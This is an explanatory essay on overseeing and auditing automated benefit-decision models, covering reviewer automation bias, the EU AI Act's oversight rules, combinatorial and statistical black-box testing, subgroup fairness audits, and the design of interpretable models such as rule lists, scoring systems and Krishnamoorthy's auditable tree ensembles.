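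The nearest person doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was patients saying they felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after accidents that get immediate publicity. She writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She shows how blame can shift using a few famous cases and their press coverage, which can't establish how often this happens.

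### Better conditions for reviewers

A defender of human oversight could object that these experiments are weak evidence of how a good reviewer would perform. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid them at most $2.50. A trained caseworker with enough time, the authority to overrule the model and well-chosen files to review might do much better.

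Some evidence supports this. Green himself mentions a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors. Such staff often know things about a family that the tool does not take into account, which may be why they did well.

Two studies from 2025 described earlier also involved professionals. The oncologists recognised the glitch in the cancer model, but a program had found it for them. The experts who looked for the decisive error in the runs of language-model agents were sometimes unsure, even though they knew that each run had failed. So professional knowledge seems to be enough to judge one suspicious result, but tracing a fault through a long process is difficult even for experts with time. Neither study compared trained with untrained reviewers, or hurried with unhurried ones, so they can't show how much training and time each contribute.

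A caseworker who reviews every decision can add more errors than she removes, so it matters which cases she is given. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. A caseworker reviews them all, corrects 60% of the wrong results, and mistakenly changes 10% of the right ones. She corrects 30 errors and creates 95, which leaves 115. Now suppose a program picks out 100 suspicious applications for her, including 40 of the 50 errors. At the same rates, she corrects 24 errors and creates 6, which leaves 32. The apartment experiments show that the first situation is realistic, because people in them made ordinary estimates worse by departing from the model.

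Few overseers seem to work under good conditions. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Green as saying that they have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Formal authority may not help much if a caseworker has to write a justification only when she overrules the model.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which starts to apply in December 2027, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Many systems used to decide about public benefits count as high-risk. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

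Under the article's fourth paragraph, the design must enable an overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and intervene and override the system. Article 26(2) also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

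Of these demands, the requirement for suitable screens and controls is best supported by the evidence, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues improved people's corrections just by changing what they saw and when. But a provider could easily mistake this finding for a reason to show more of the model on the screen.

A reviewer can realistically interpret a formula with two inputs or a set of ten rules correctly. For a model with 200 trees, she needs a program to explain it, and even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee that she will notice a mistake. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much.

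Whether monitoring catches an anomaly depends on who does it. A caseworker sees one file at a time, but the error in the tax data might be obvious only in the weekly totals, as a sudden rise in held payments for seasonal workers. An agency that assigns monitoring only to caseworkers might therefore meet the wording of the requirement without achieving its purpose.

The demand for awareness of automation bias has the weakest support. People can know about a bias and still be unable to resist it, and Green found little reason to think that training solves the problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a vendor can put a warning in the manual, but the housing office decides how many files a caseworker has to finish each day. The paper also argues that a duty to make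 people aware of something is difficult to enforce.

For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the fifth paragraph also forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement would be disproportionate. A second reviewer helps most if she reaches her own decision before learning the first reviewer's. If both see the system's answer before they start, they may well make the same mistake.

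## What testing from outside can and cannot find

A caseworker sees only the applications that arrive, so she may not encounter a fault until it has already stopped someone's payment. An auditor with black-box access can look for faults deliberately by submitting invented applications. If she knows that an invented applicant is entitled to the benefit, she can check the decision against the law. She can also compare decisions with each other. For example, a tenants' association could submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's working hours, and count the pairs that get different decisions.

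Testing from outside requires no knowledge of trees, rules or code, but the auditor can submit only a tiny share of the applications that people might make.

### Covering a billion cases with a few tests

Suppose an application consists of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. There are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible applications, and submitting them all at one per second would take 34 years.

But few faults depend on all 30 answers. The interaction in the housing agency's risk model needs only two, irregular hours and a recent move. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a formula for counting such combinations. With n inputs that have v possible values each, the number of combinations of t values is

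vᵗ × n! / [t! (n − t)!]

For 30 yes-or-no questions, that makes 4 × 435 = 1,740 pairs of answers and 8 × 4,060 = 32,480 triples.

Each application contains answers to all 30 questions, so it tests 435 pairs of answers at once. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a list of tests that together include every combination of answers to any t questions at least once. With three yes-or-no questions, four tests cover every pair of answers: no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no.

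Eight tests are enough to cover every combination of answers to any two of 30 yes-or-no questions. In the first test, every answer is no. In the other seven, each question gets a yes exactly four times, and no two questions get their yeses in the same four tests. This is possible because there are 35 ways to pick four tests out of seven. Any two questions both get a yes in at least one test, because two sets of four can't fit into seven tests without overlapping. Each question also gets a yes in some test where the other gets a no, because their sets of four differ. The first test covers the case where both answers are no.

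Covering larger combinations takes more tests. According to NIST, the number grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of inputs, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of inputs combined. Doubling the inputs from 30 to 60 therefore adds only about a fifth more tests, while adding values to each input increases the number much faster. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. One tool could cover all pairs of values with 180 tests, but the paper estimates that covering all combinations of four values might take 20,000.

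### How many conditions a failure needs

Covering arrays are useful only if failures depend on few inputs. To check whether they do, Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In one earlier study, tests of all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws behind 109 recalls of medical devices, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In another, on a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

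NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure depends on more than six conditions at once, an auditor who tests every combination of six conditions has in effect tested everything, at least for inputs with few possible values. NIST says several studies found that this kind of testing caught every fault that exhaustive testing did.

NIST described the evidence as "certainly not conclusive" on an older data page, and there is reason to think it looks better than it is. The medical study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 had enough information to count the conditions behind each failure. Failures that need ten conditions could be missing from the records because they rarely happen, and when they do, people may not work out what caused them.

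Hand-written rules probably follow the pattern fairly well, since few authors would write a rule with ten conditions. A learned model is different because it can add up many small effects. Suppose each yes adds 3 points to the risk score and the agency holds the payment if the score is above 70. It takes 24 yeses to reach 72 points, so the hold depends on 24 answers at once. A covering array for combinations of six doesn't guarantee a test with at least 24 yeses, and only about one in 1,400 possible applications has that many.

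If the auditor could see the scores, this model would be easy to understand. She could submit one application with every answer no and 30 with a single yes each, and see that every yes adds 3 points. If she could see only the decisions, she would get "pay" all 31 times.

Continuous numerical inputs cause another problem. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* points out that testers must first reduce them to a finite set of values. They usually assume that the system treats all values within a range alike. The glitch described earlier, a dip in the score for declared incomes between €1,500 and €1,520, breaks that assumption. An auditor who tests only one income between €1,400 and €1,600 would most likely miss it.

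There is little direct evidence on learned models. *TestifAI* (2026) states as an assumption that most failures come from a few factors. *M³-Test* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, notes that covering more of a network's internal activations doesn't always find more defects. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), an object detector's results on combinatorial test sets did not match its developer's published quality figures. A covering array is designed to include rare combinations as often as common ones, so its failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use, and the mismatch doesn't show that the tests missed faults.

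Even with a complete covering array, an auditor who sees a payment held still has to find out which combination of answers caused the hold and whether it was wrong. In most of the eight test applications above, about half the answers are yes, so several combinations could be responsible.

### What a clean sample proves

To estimate how often a system fails, an auditor can draw cases at random. Suppose she tests N applications and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

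p = 3 / N

If 3,000 tests find no failures, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.1%. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact numbers of clean tests needed for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% as 29, 299 and 2,995. If an agency handles 100,000 applications a year, a failure rate just under 0.1% could still mean nearly 100 wrongful decisions.

Random testing is unlikely to find rare faults. A fault that needs 20 particular answers out of the 30 affects one in 1,048,576 possible applications. An auditor who draws 3,000 of these applications at random has about a 0.3% chance of hitting the fault, and she would need around three million for a 95% chance. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that an auditor who knows only the system's answers to her queries must test every possible input to be certain there are no faults, which here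 means all 1.07 billion.

That doesn't make clean results worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strongly a result should shift someone's belief between two failure rates, one twice the other. These are the odds for 520 tests:

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 7 to 1 for the lower rate |
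| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

In the top right entry, a single failure in 520 tests is a good sign, because the auditor should expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. In the bottom row, a clean result is almost certain at either rate, so she learns almost nothing from it.

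Kaur also shows that a well-chosen test can replace thousands of random ones. Suppose a test would expose a problem 90% of the time in a bad system and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. A single clean result then favours the acceptable system by 9 to 1. If each random prompt exposed a problem 0.1% of the time in the bad system and 0.05% in the acceptable one, it would take roughly 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. But an outsider often needs information from inside the agency to know what to test.

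All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have rarely tested in snow. A customer in a snowy region meets those conditions on nearly every trip. Similarly, an auditor who tests a system with copies of last summer's applications may include hardly any from seasonal workers, while the office gets hundreds of them in January.

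Sometimes an auditor can learn about failures from cases that come close to them. If a score above 70 is a failure, and 1,000 tests produce none but several scores of 68 and 69, she should expect some failures among 90,000 real applications. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this idea to extrapolate from tests of between 100 and 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000 queries in use. Such forecasts can fail when real use includes something the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried them on offensive prompts, and they underestimated the worst score in use for all eleven language models tested.

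Testers can also estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. If 12 kinds have each turned up exactly once in 3,000 tests, a standard estimate is 12 / 3,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. Its simulations drew repeatedly from 4,961 coding sessions whose failures were already known, so the researchers could compare the limit with the true value. An auditor of a new system cannot make this comparison, and somebody still has to decide which failures count as the same kind.

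### Unfairness that single attributes hide

A system can pass a fairness test on each attribute and still exclude whole groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate this with race and gender. Suppose a population consists of four equal groups and a system approves people as follows:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
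| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares approval rates by sex and then by race can find a 50% rate for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, even though the system refuses every Black woman and every white man.

With two yes-or-no attributes, she can check all four groups. With 18, there are 262,144 groups if each group specifies every attribute, and 387 million if a group can leave some open. Attributes with more than two possible values, such as income, allow even more groups.

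Kearns and colleagues don't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They consider groups that a certain type of rule can describe, and measure unfairness as

(share of the population in the group) × (gap between the group's rate and the overall rate)

For Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Including the size of the group keeps an auditor from drawing conclusions from three people, but it can also hide large differences in small groups. If seasonal workers are 2% of applicants and their approval rate is 25 percentage points below average, the result is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and the system would pass a limit of 0.01.

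Searching for the worst group takes so long that it is a bigger obstacle than collecting enough data. The number of cases the auditor needs grows only moderately with the number of attributes, even when the number of groups grows very quickly.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially the same problem as weak agnostic learning, in which a program looks for a rule that predicts yes-or-no labels somewhat better than a coin toss. The program must find one whenever the class of rules it searches contains a good enough rule, and it can't assume that any rule predicts the labels perfectly.

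A program that is good at predicting decisions from protected attributes is also a good auditor. Suppose someone tries to guess the system's decisions from race and gender alone. She guesses "refused" for Black women and "approved" for everyone else. She is right about every group except white men, so she is right 75% of the time. Her guesses succeed because the system treats people unfairly. Conversely, if a rule based on these attributes predicts the decisions better than chance, then the people it picks out, or everyone else, must have an unusual approval rate.

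Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules, such as linear threshold rules, which work like the linear models described earlier, and lists of conditions joined by "and". Under standard assumptions, no program can always find the unfair group in polynomial time. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that linear threshold groups remain hard to audit even when the attributes follow a normal distribution. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this to rules whose threshold is zero.

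An auditor can avoid the hard problem by checking fewer groups. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, only 7,176 groups are defined by three attributes or fewer, and a computer can check them all quickly. But if she tests each at the usual 5% level, about 359 would look unfair by chance even in a fair system. She would need a stricter threshold or a second sample to confirm her findings.

Programs that predict well in practice may also audit well in practice, despite the worst-case proof. Kearns and colleagues used this to train fairer models through a game with two players:

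1. A learner proposes a model that makes few errors.
2. An auditor searches for the group with the greatest unfairness.
3. If the unfairness is above a set limit, the learner incurs a penalty for that group and proposes a new model.
4. The players repeat this thousands of times, each responding to the average of the other's earlier moves. The final result picks at random among the learner's models.

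They tested it on data from 1,994 US communities, training a model to predict which ones were in the top 30% for violent crime. The model used 122 facts about each community, and the auditor could define groups by 18 of them, mostly about race. Unfairness meant differences across groups in how often the model wrongly labelled a community as high-crime. A model that always predicted low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The game produced a range of models, from one with a 12% error rate and unfairness of 0.025 to one with a 21% error rate and no unfairness.

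"No unfairness" means that the auditor found none using a quick regression method that isn't guaranteed to find the worst group. The researchers also measured the results on the same records they had used for training, and those records describe communities rather than individuals. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary computer can look for unfairness in far more groups than a person could list.

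Such searches seem necessary in practice. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which common methods for making models fair often equalised results between groups defined by one attribute but left substantial differences between groups defined by several.

### How many queries an audit needs

Each query may cost money, and an agency may limit how many an outsider can submit. Researchers have therefore recently studied whether auditors can get the same answer with fewer queries.

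Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured how much better a model ranks cases from one group than from another. For a hate-speech filter, for example, they compared how often it scores a hateful comment above a harmless one for comments about each group. Their method, BAFA, starts with a small sample of the model's answers and trains two substitute models that roughly match the answers so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the original model on the cases where the substitutes disagree most, retrains them, and repeats this until the range between the two gaps is narrow enough.

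They tested it on a filter that they had deliberately made biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model that guessed people's professions from biographies. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell to the given margin:

| System | Margin of error | BAFA | Random sampling balanced by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hate-speech filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
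| Biased hate-speech filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving is greatest for the system with severe bias and the strict margin, and small for the commercial model with the looser margin. The true gap in the commercial model was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even a margin of 0.02 might leave an auditor unsure whether there was a gap worth acting on.

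Hartmann and colleagues could count the queries this way because they knew the true gap. A real auditor has to use the range between the two substitutes to decide when to stop. She also needs a large pool of cases labeled with the correct answer and group membership. The study used about 50,000 per system. For housing claims, collecting these cases could cost far more than the queries.

Srivastava proves that choosing queries carefully doesn't help in the worst case, where faults are scattered among the inputs with no pattern. If a share ε of the inputs is faulty, each query has a chance ε of hitting a fault, however cleverly the auditor uses the earlier answers. BAFA does better because similar comments tend to get similar scores, so the auditor can learn from each answer about cases not yet tried.

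Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study how many queries an auditor needs to measure differences between several groups. Earlier methods often reconstructed the whole model first, which takes more queries than necessary and could let the auditor copy a trade secret. Ajarra and Basu learn only how the model treats the groups relative to one another. They prove upper and lower limits on the number of queries. These limits depend partly on how many comparisons between people in different groups a model could change independently. If there are many, the auditor can infer little about some comparisons from others and has to check more of them. In their experiments, the auditor could measure fairness accurately while several different models still fitted all her observations.

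The owner of a model could also run most of the evaluations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the owner claims, for instance, that the model makes mistakes in 3% of cases, and the auditor checks the claim. For a margin g, the owner runs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor about 1/g. Ignoring constant factors, a margin of 1% requires roughly 10,000 evaluations from the owner and 100 from the auditor. The auditor must also be able to run the program that generates the test cases, so the procedure requires slightly more than black-box access.

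### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only test a system from outside have to guess which inputs matter, can't examine components separately, and learn little about how to repair the problems they find. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased.

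White-box access allows more systematic searches. For a neural network, a program can calculate which small change to an input would push the output furthest towards a failure, and repeat this until it finds one. This doesn't work for tree ensembles, because their scores change in jumps, but an auditor who has the trees can use the solvers described earlier to search directly for a glitch that an outsider could find only by chance.

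Casper and colleagues rely mostly on research about image and language models, and they survey the techniques rather than compare complete audits with and without access. White-box access also doesn't remove the problem of combinations. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports experiments on the attention heads of language models, the parts that carry information between words. Ruling out every head individually as an explanation for a behaviour took between 672 and 2,560 queries per model, while ruling out every pair took at least 110,000.

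*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit, and notes that it works on every kind of model and shows how the system actually behaves. It also lets the vendor keep its model secret, and is usually cheaper because the auditor needs no specialists in the vendor's software. Someone who wants to know whether the agency refuses more Black women than white women can find out more directly by counting refusals than by studying 200 trees.

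Secrecy is perhaps the weakest reason to limit auditors to testing from outside. Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to run white-box tests on the owner's computers without copying the model, or to work at the owner's premises under confidentiality agreements. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities, which are hardly less sensitive than a benefit model. These arrangements cost money, and the remote tools are still under development.

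An operator may also behave differently when it knows it is being audited. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state in their reports what access they had, so that readers can judge how far to trust a clean result.

They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, internal test results and details of how an organisation uses the system. The restaurant worker's case shows why this can matter more than access to the model. An invented applicant has no tax record, so the auditor would probably have to make up the income difference too and start her tests at the risk model. Those tests would skip the matching program, where the error lies, and reading all 200 of the model's trees wouldn't reveal the error either. But if the agency told her when the tax data had changed, she could take real applications from before that date, rerun them with the new figures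 and see whose payments would now stop.

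## Models built to be small enough to audit

The housing agency could spare an auditor most of the work of reading 200 trees by using a smaller model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, organisations should use models that people can read instead of opaque models with separate explanations.

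### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If it imitated the opaque model perfectly, the agency could use it and discard the original. An explanation that leaves the original necessary must therefore be wrong for some applicants. If it agrees with the original for 90% of them, the other 10% get a false account, and nobody knows who they are.

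An imitation can also predict well while using different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race.

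Her objection doesn't apply to every explanation. The sufficient reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues computed for boosted ensembles are exact. But each covers a single decision, so an auditor would need a great many of them to check the whole model.

Defenders of opaque models usually say that they are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results helped the team more, because it let them find and repair problems in the data. She also gives a list of rules for predicting an arrest within two years:

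1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list made errors at about the same rates as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

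The comparison is weak evidence about boosted ensembles, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. She bases the wider claim on other studies of reoffending, which found that readable models and standard machine-learning models were about equally accurate.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. When data are limited, many models may be almost equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and a larger set is more likely to contain a simple model. She only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, so her argument is a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

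Firms have little incentive to look for readable models. A company can charge for every COMPAS score but could hardly charge for a list of three rules. Rudin therefore suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require firms to report how accurate the readable alternatives were, so the housing agency would at least know how much accuracy it gained from the extra complexity.

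### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

Readable models stay readable mostly by limiting interactions, and each kind does so differently.

In a rule list, the program tries the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. CORELS, the program that produced the list above, searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Conditions can interact within a rule, as age and sex do in the first one. But only one rule decides each case, so nobody has to add up effects from different rules.

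The drawback is that a rule's meaning depends on all the earlier rules having failed. This makes no difference in Rudin's example, where the first three rules all predict an arrest, but it does in this one:

1. If the applicant has a disabled child, pay.
2. Otherwise, if the income difference is above 10%, hold the payment.
3. Otherwise, pay.

Read on its own, rule 2 seems to stop every payment with a large income difference, but it never affects a family with a disabled child. To understand the last rule in a list of 50, a reader has to remember that the 49 earlier conditions failed.

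In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) object that people who read such models directly often get the reasons wrong. Suppose an applicant has no disabled child and an income difference of 4%. She reaches rule 3, so a caseworker might tell her that she was paid because she has no disabled child and a small income difference. But the small difference is enough by itself, since she would also have been paid if she had a disabled child. The same happens with the paths of decision trees, and larger models can include a great many unnecessary conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see a use for these models, because a program can compute the exact reasons quickly.

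A scoring system gives points for yes-or-no facts and adds them up. Rudin shows one with five items about age and past arrests, each worth one point or minus one. A total of −1 means an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. Each item contributes the same number of points whatever the other answers are. If irregular hours matter only after a recent move, the score can't reflect that unless somebody makes the combination a separate item.

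Scoring systems also lose detail, because each item only records which side of a threshold a person is on. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured this loss on a model that predicted loan defaults from 42 inputs with a single equation. On their measure, random guessing would score about 0.10 and a perfect model 1. The equation scored 0.886, and 0.885 after they removed all but the six or seven most important inputs. When they turned it into a scorecard, the score fell to 0.329.

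A scorecard could probably do better than this. Lumadjeng and colleagues split most inputs at the median and did not look for better thresholds. Rudin warns that rounding an existing model into points tends to give poor results, and recommends programs that search directly for the best whole-number points.

Additive models keep the detail. They have the form

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + selected pair terms f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

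Each f can be any curve, and a reader can see on a graph how the score changes with rent. The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). According to *InterpretML* (2019), it learns the curves by boosting on one input at a time, then automatically detects useful pairs of inputs. A pair term can represent the interaction between irregular hours and a move. But if irregular hours matter only for people who have both moved and changed employer, the interaction involves three inputs, and the EBM won't find it unless somebody specifies the combination in advance.

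Pair terms also make the curves ambiguous. A model could give 10 points for irregular hours and 10 more if the applicant has also moved. It could instead give no points for irregular hours themselves and use the pair term to add 10 for applicants with irregular hours who haven't moved and 20 for those who have. Both versions produce the same scores, but the curve for irregular hours shows 10 points in the first and none in the second. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a step called purification, which chooses one way to divide the points so that each curve shows the whole effect of its own input.

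### One tree for each variable

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, tries to keep interactions among several inputs while making the model short enough to read. The method builds a small tree ensemble in three stages:

1. A program makes a list of building blocks. These are the original variables, a limited number of yes-or-no patterns that combine at most two of them, such as "irregular hours and a recent move", and optionally some sums, differences or products. It records which variables each block came from.
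2. It grows up to ten small trees in sequence, each aimed at the errors that remain. Once a tree has used a variable, no later tree may use it or any block made from it. The program keeps a tree only if it reduces the error on the training data.
3. It throws away the values in the leaves and keeps only the trees' structure. A single regression then sets the weights of all the leaves together, along with those of any unused building blocks, which Krishnamoorthy calls direct terms. A penalty pushes many of these weights to zero.

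The third stage addresses a problem with ordinary boosting, which finalizes the values in an early tree before building the later trees. When Krishnamoorthy left this stage out, accuracy fell on ten of twelve datasets.

The constraint in the second stage, called source disjointness, means that no two trees share an input. Suppose one tree uses irregular hours and a recent move, and another uses the income difference and the rent. A reviewer can find out how the trees use a recent move by reading only the first one, whereas in the agency's boosted model a move might appear in dozens of trees. However, the trees can't represent an interaction between a recent move and the income difference, because those inputs are in different trees.

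The direct terms weaken the guarantee. Krishnamoorthy's proof assumes that these terms share no variables with the trees, but the published algorithm excludes only the exact building blocks that the trees used, and the experiments, as described, also allowed shared variables. A strict version that forbids all sharing cut the average number of direct terms from about twelve per model to between one and two, and lowered accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount.

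### Counting what an auditor has to read

Krishnamoorthy measures audit load, the number of conditions a reviewer must read, in two ways. Model inspection units count the conditions on every path to a leaf with a non-zero weight, plus the active direct terms. Instance inspection units are the average number of conditions behind one prediction.

Suppose a model has two trees and three direct terms, and each tree has four leaves, all two conditions deep. If one of the eight leaves has a weight of zero, the model has 7 × 2 + 3 = 17 model inspection units. A typical prediction uses one path in each tree and the three direct terms, or 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 units. An ordinary model of 200 full trees of depth 4 has 200 × 16 × 4 = 12,800 units, and each prediction uses 800. The total of 12,800 is higher than the 3,000 conditions counted earlier because this measure counts a condition once for every path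 that passes through it.

Krishnamoorthy tested the method on twelve datasets, mostly medical, with between 87 and 11,500 cases each. The table gives averages. It measures accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | AUC | Model inspection units (median) | Instance inspection units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy's method | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30 |
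| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 29 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 |
| LightGBM | 0.836 | 3,244 (1,245) | 318 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 (4,844) | 342 |

XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used boosting programs. RuleFit selects rules from an ensemble and weights them. Depending on the dataset, XGBoost needed 9 to 87 times as many model inspection units as Krishnamoorthy's method. XGBoost was slightly more accurate on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the other. The median difference in accuracy was only 0.006, but the advantage was consistent enough to be statistically significant.

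The EBM, which people usually call interpretable, was the most accurate model on average. That supports Rudin's claim about accuracy, although nine of the datasets had fewer than 310 cases, and simpler models tend to do relatively well on small samples. But on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the EBM had 12,593 model inspection units, more than eight times as many as XGBoost, while Krishnamoorthy's method had 46.

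This result depends heavily on how one counts. Most of the EBM's units are steps in its curves and grids. In this test it could have at most ten pair terms, so an auditor of the breast cancer model would look at 30 curves and no more than ten grids. She might take in a smooth curve with hundreds of steps at a glance, though she could easily miss a narrow glitch. Under a law like the one Rudin proposes, a court would have to decide whether this model was readable, and counting steps would suggest the opposite answer from counting curves and grids.

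The unit count can also make a model look easier to audit than it is. RuleFit had fewer units than Krishnamoorthy's method on three datasets, but its rules overlap. In a model that classified crabs, two rules covered almost the same animals, and one lowered the score by 1.23 while the other raised it by 0.17. Up to 35 rules applied to a single crab. Each rule is easy to read, but none gives the model's classification on its own.

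Krishnamoorthy's *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), an earlier paper about a different method, counts whole components instead, so a rule with four conditions counts as one. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that this understates the work of auditing RuleFit, whose rules are longer.

### Whether fewer conditions make better audits

Krishnamoorthy did not test either method with people and writes that only studies with experts can show whether lower counts save time or improve decisions.

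The closest evidence is about predicting a model's output. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what small models would answer, and then what they would answer if one input changed slightly. The models had only two, three or five inputs. Guessing would have been right half the time. Among the 930 people whose answers counted, the results were as follows:

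| Model | Correct on the original case | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to get each answer. Participants took longer when there were more operations for all three kinds of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. Some participants needed over half an hour for a neural network. Even with the trees, almost a quarter of the answers were wrong, so readers can still make mistakes when following a short model.

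Other studies cast doubt on whether the number of conditions is the right thing to measure. That number leaves out new concepts, which slowed readers most in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) found no significant effect of complexity. It did find that people who had learned from rules did worse once the rules were off the screen, while people who had learned from weights did about equally well either way.

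People's preferences are also a poor guide to choosing a model. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people several versions of the same models without saying how accurate each was. Those in AI research chose a points-based version 72% of the time, although these versions had lost most of their accuracy on the loan data. People in finance and risk more often chose a rule that listed which inputs raise or lower the risk.

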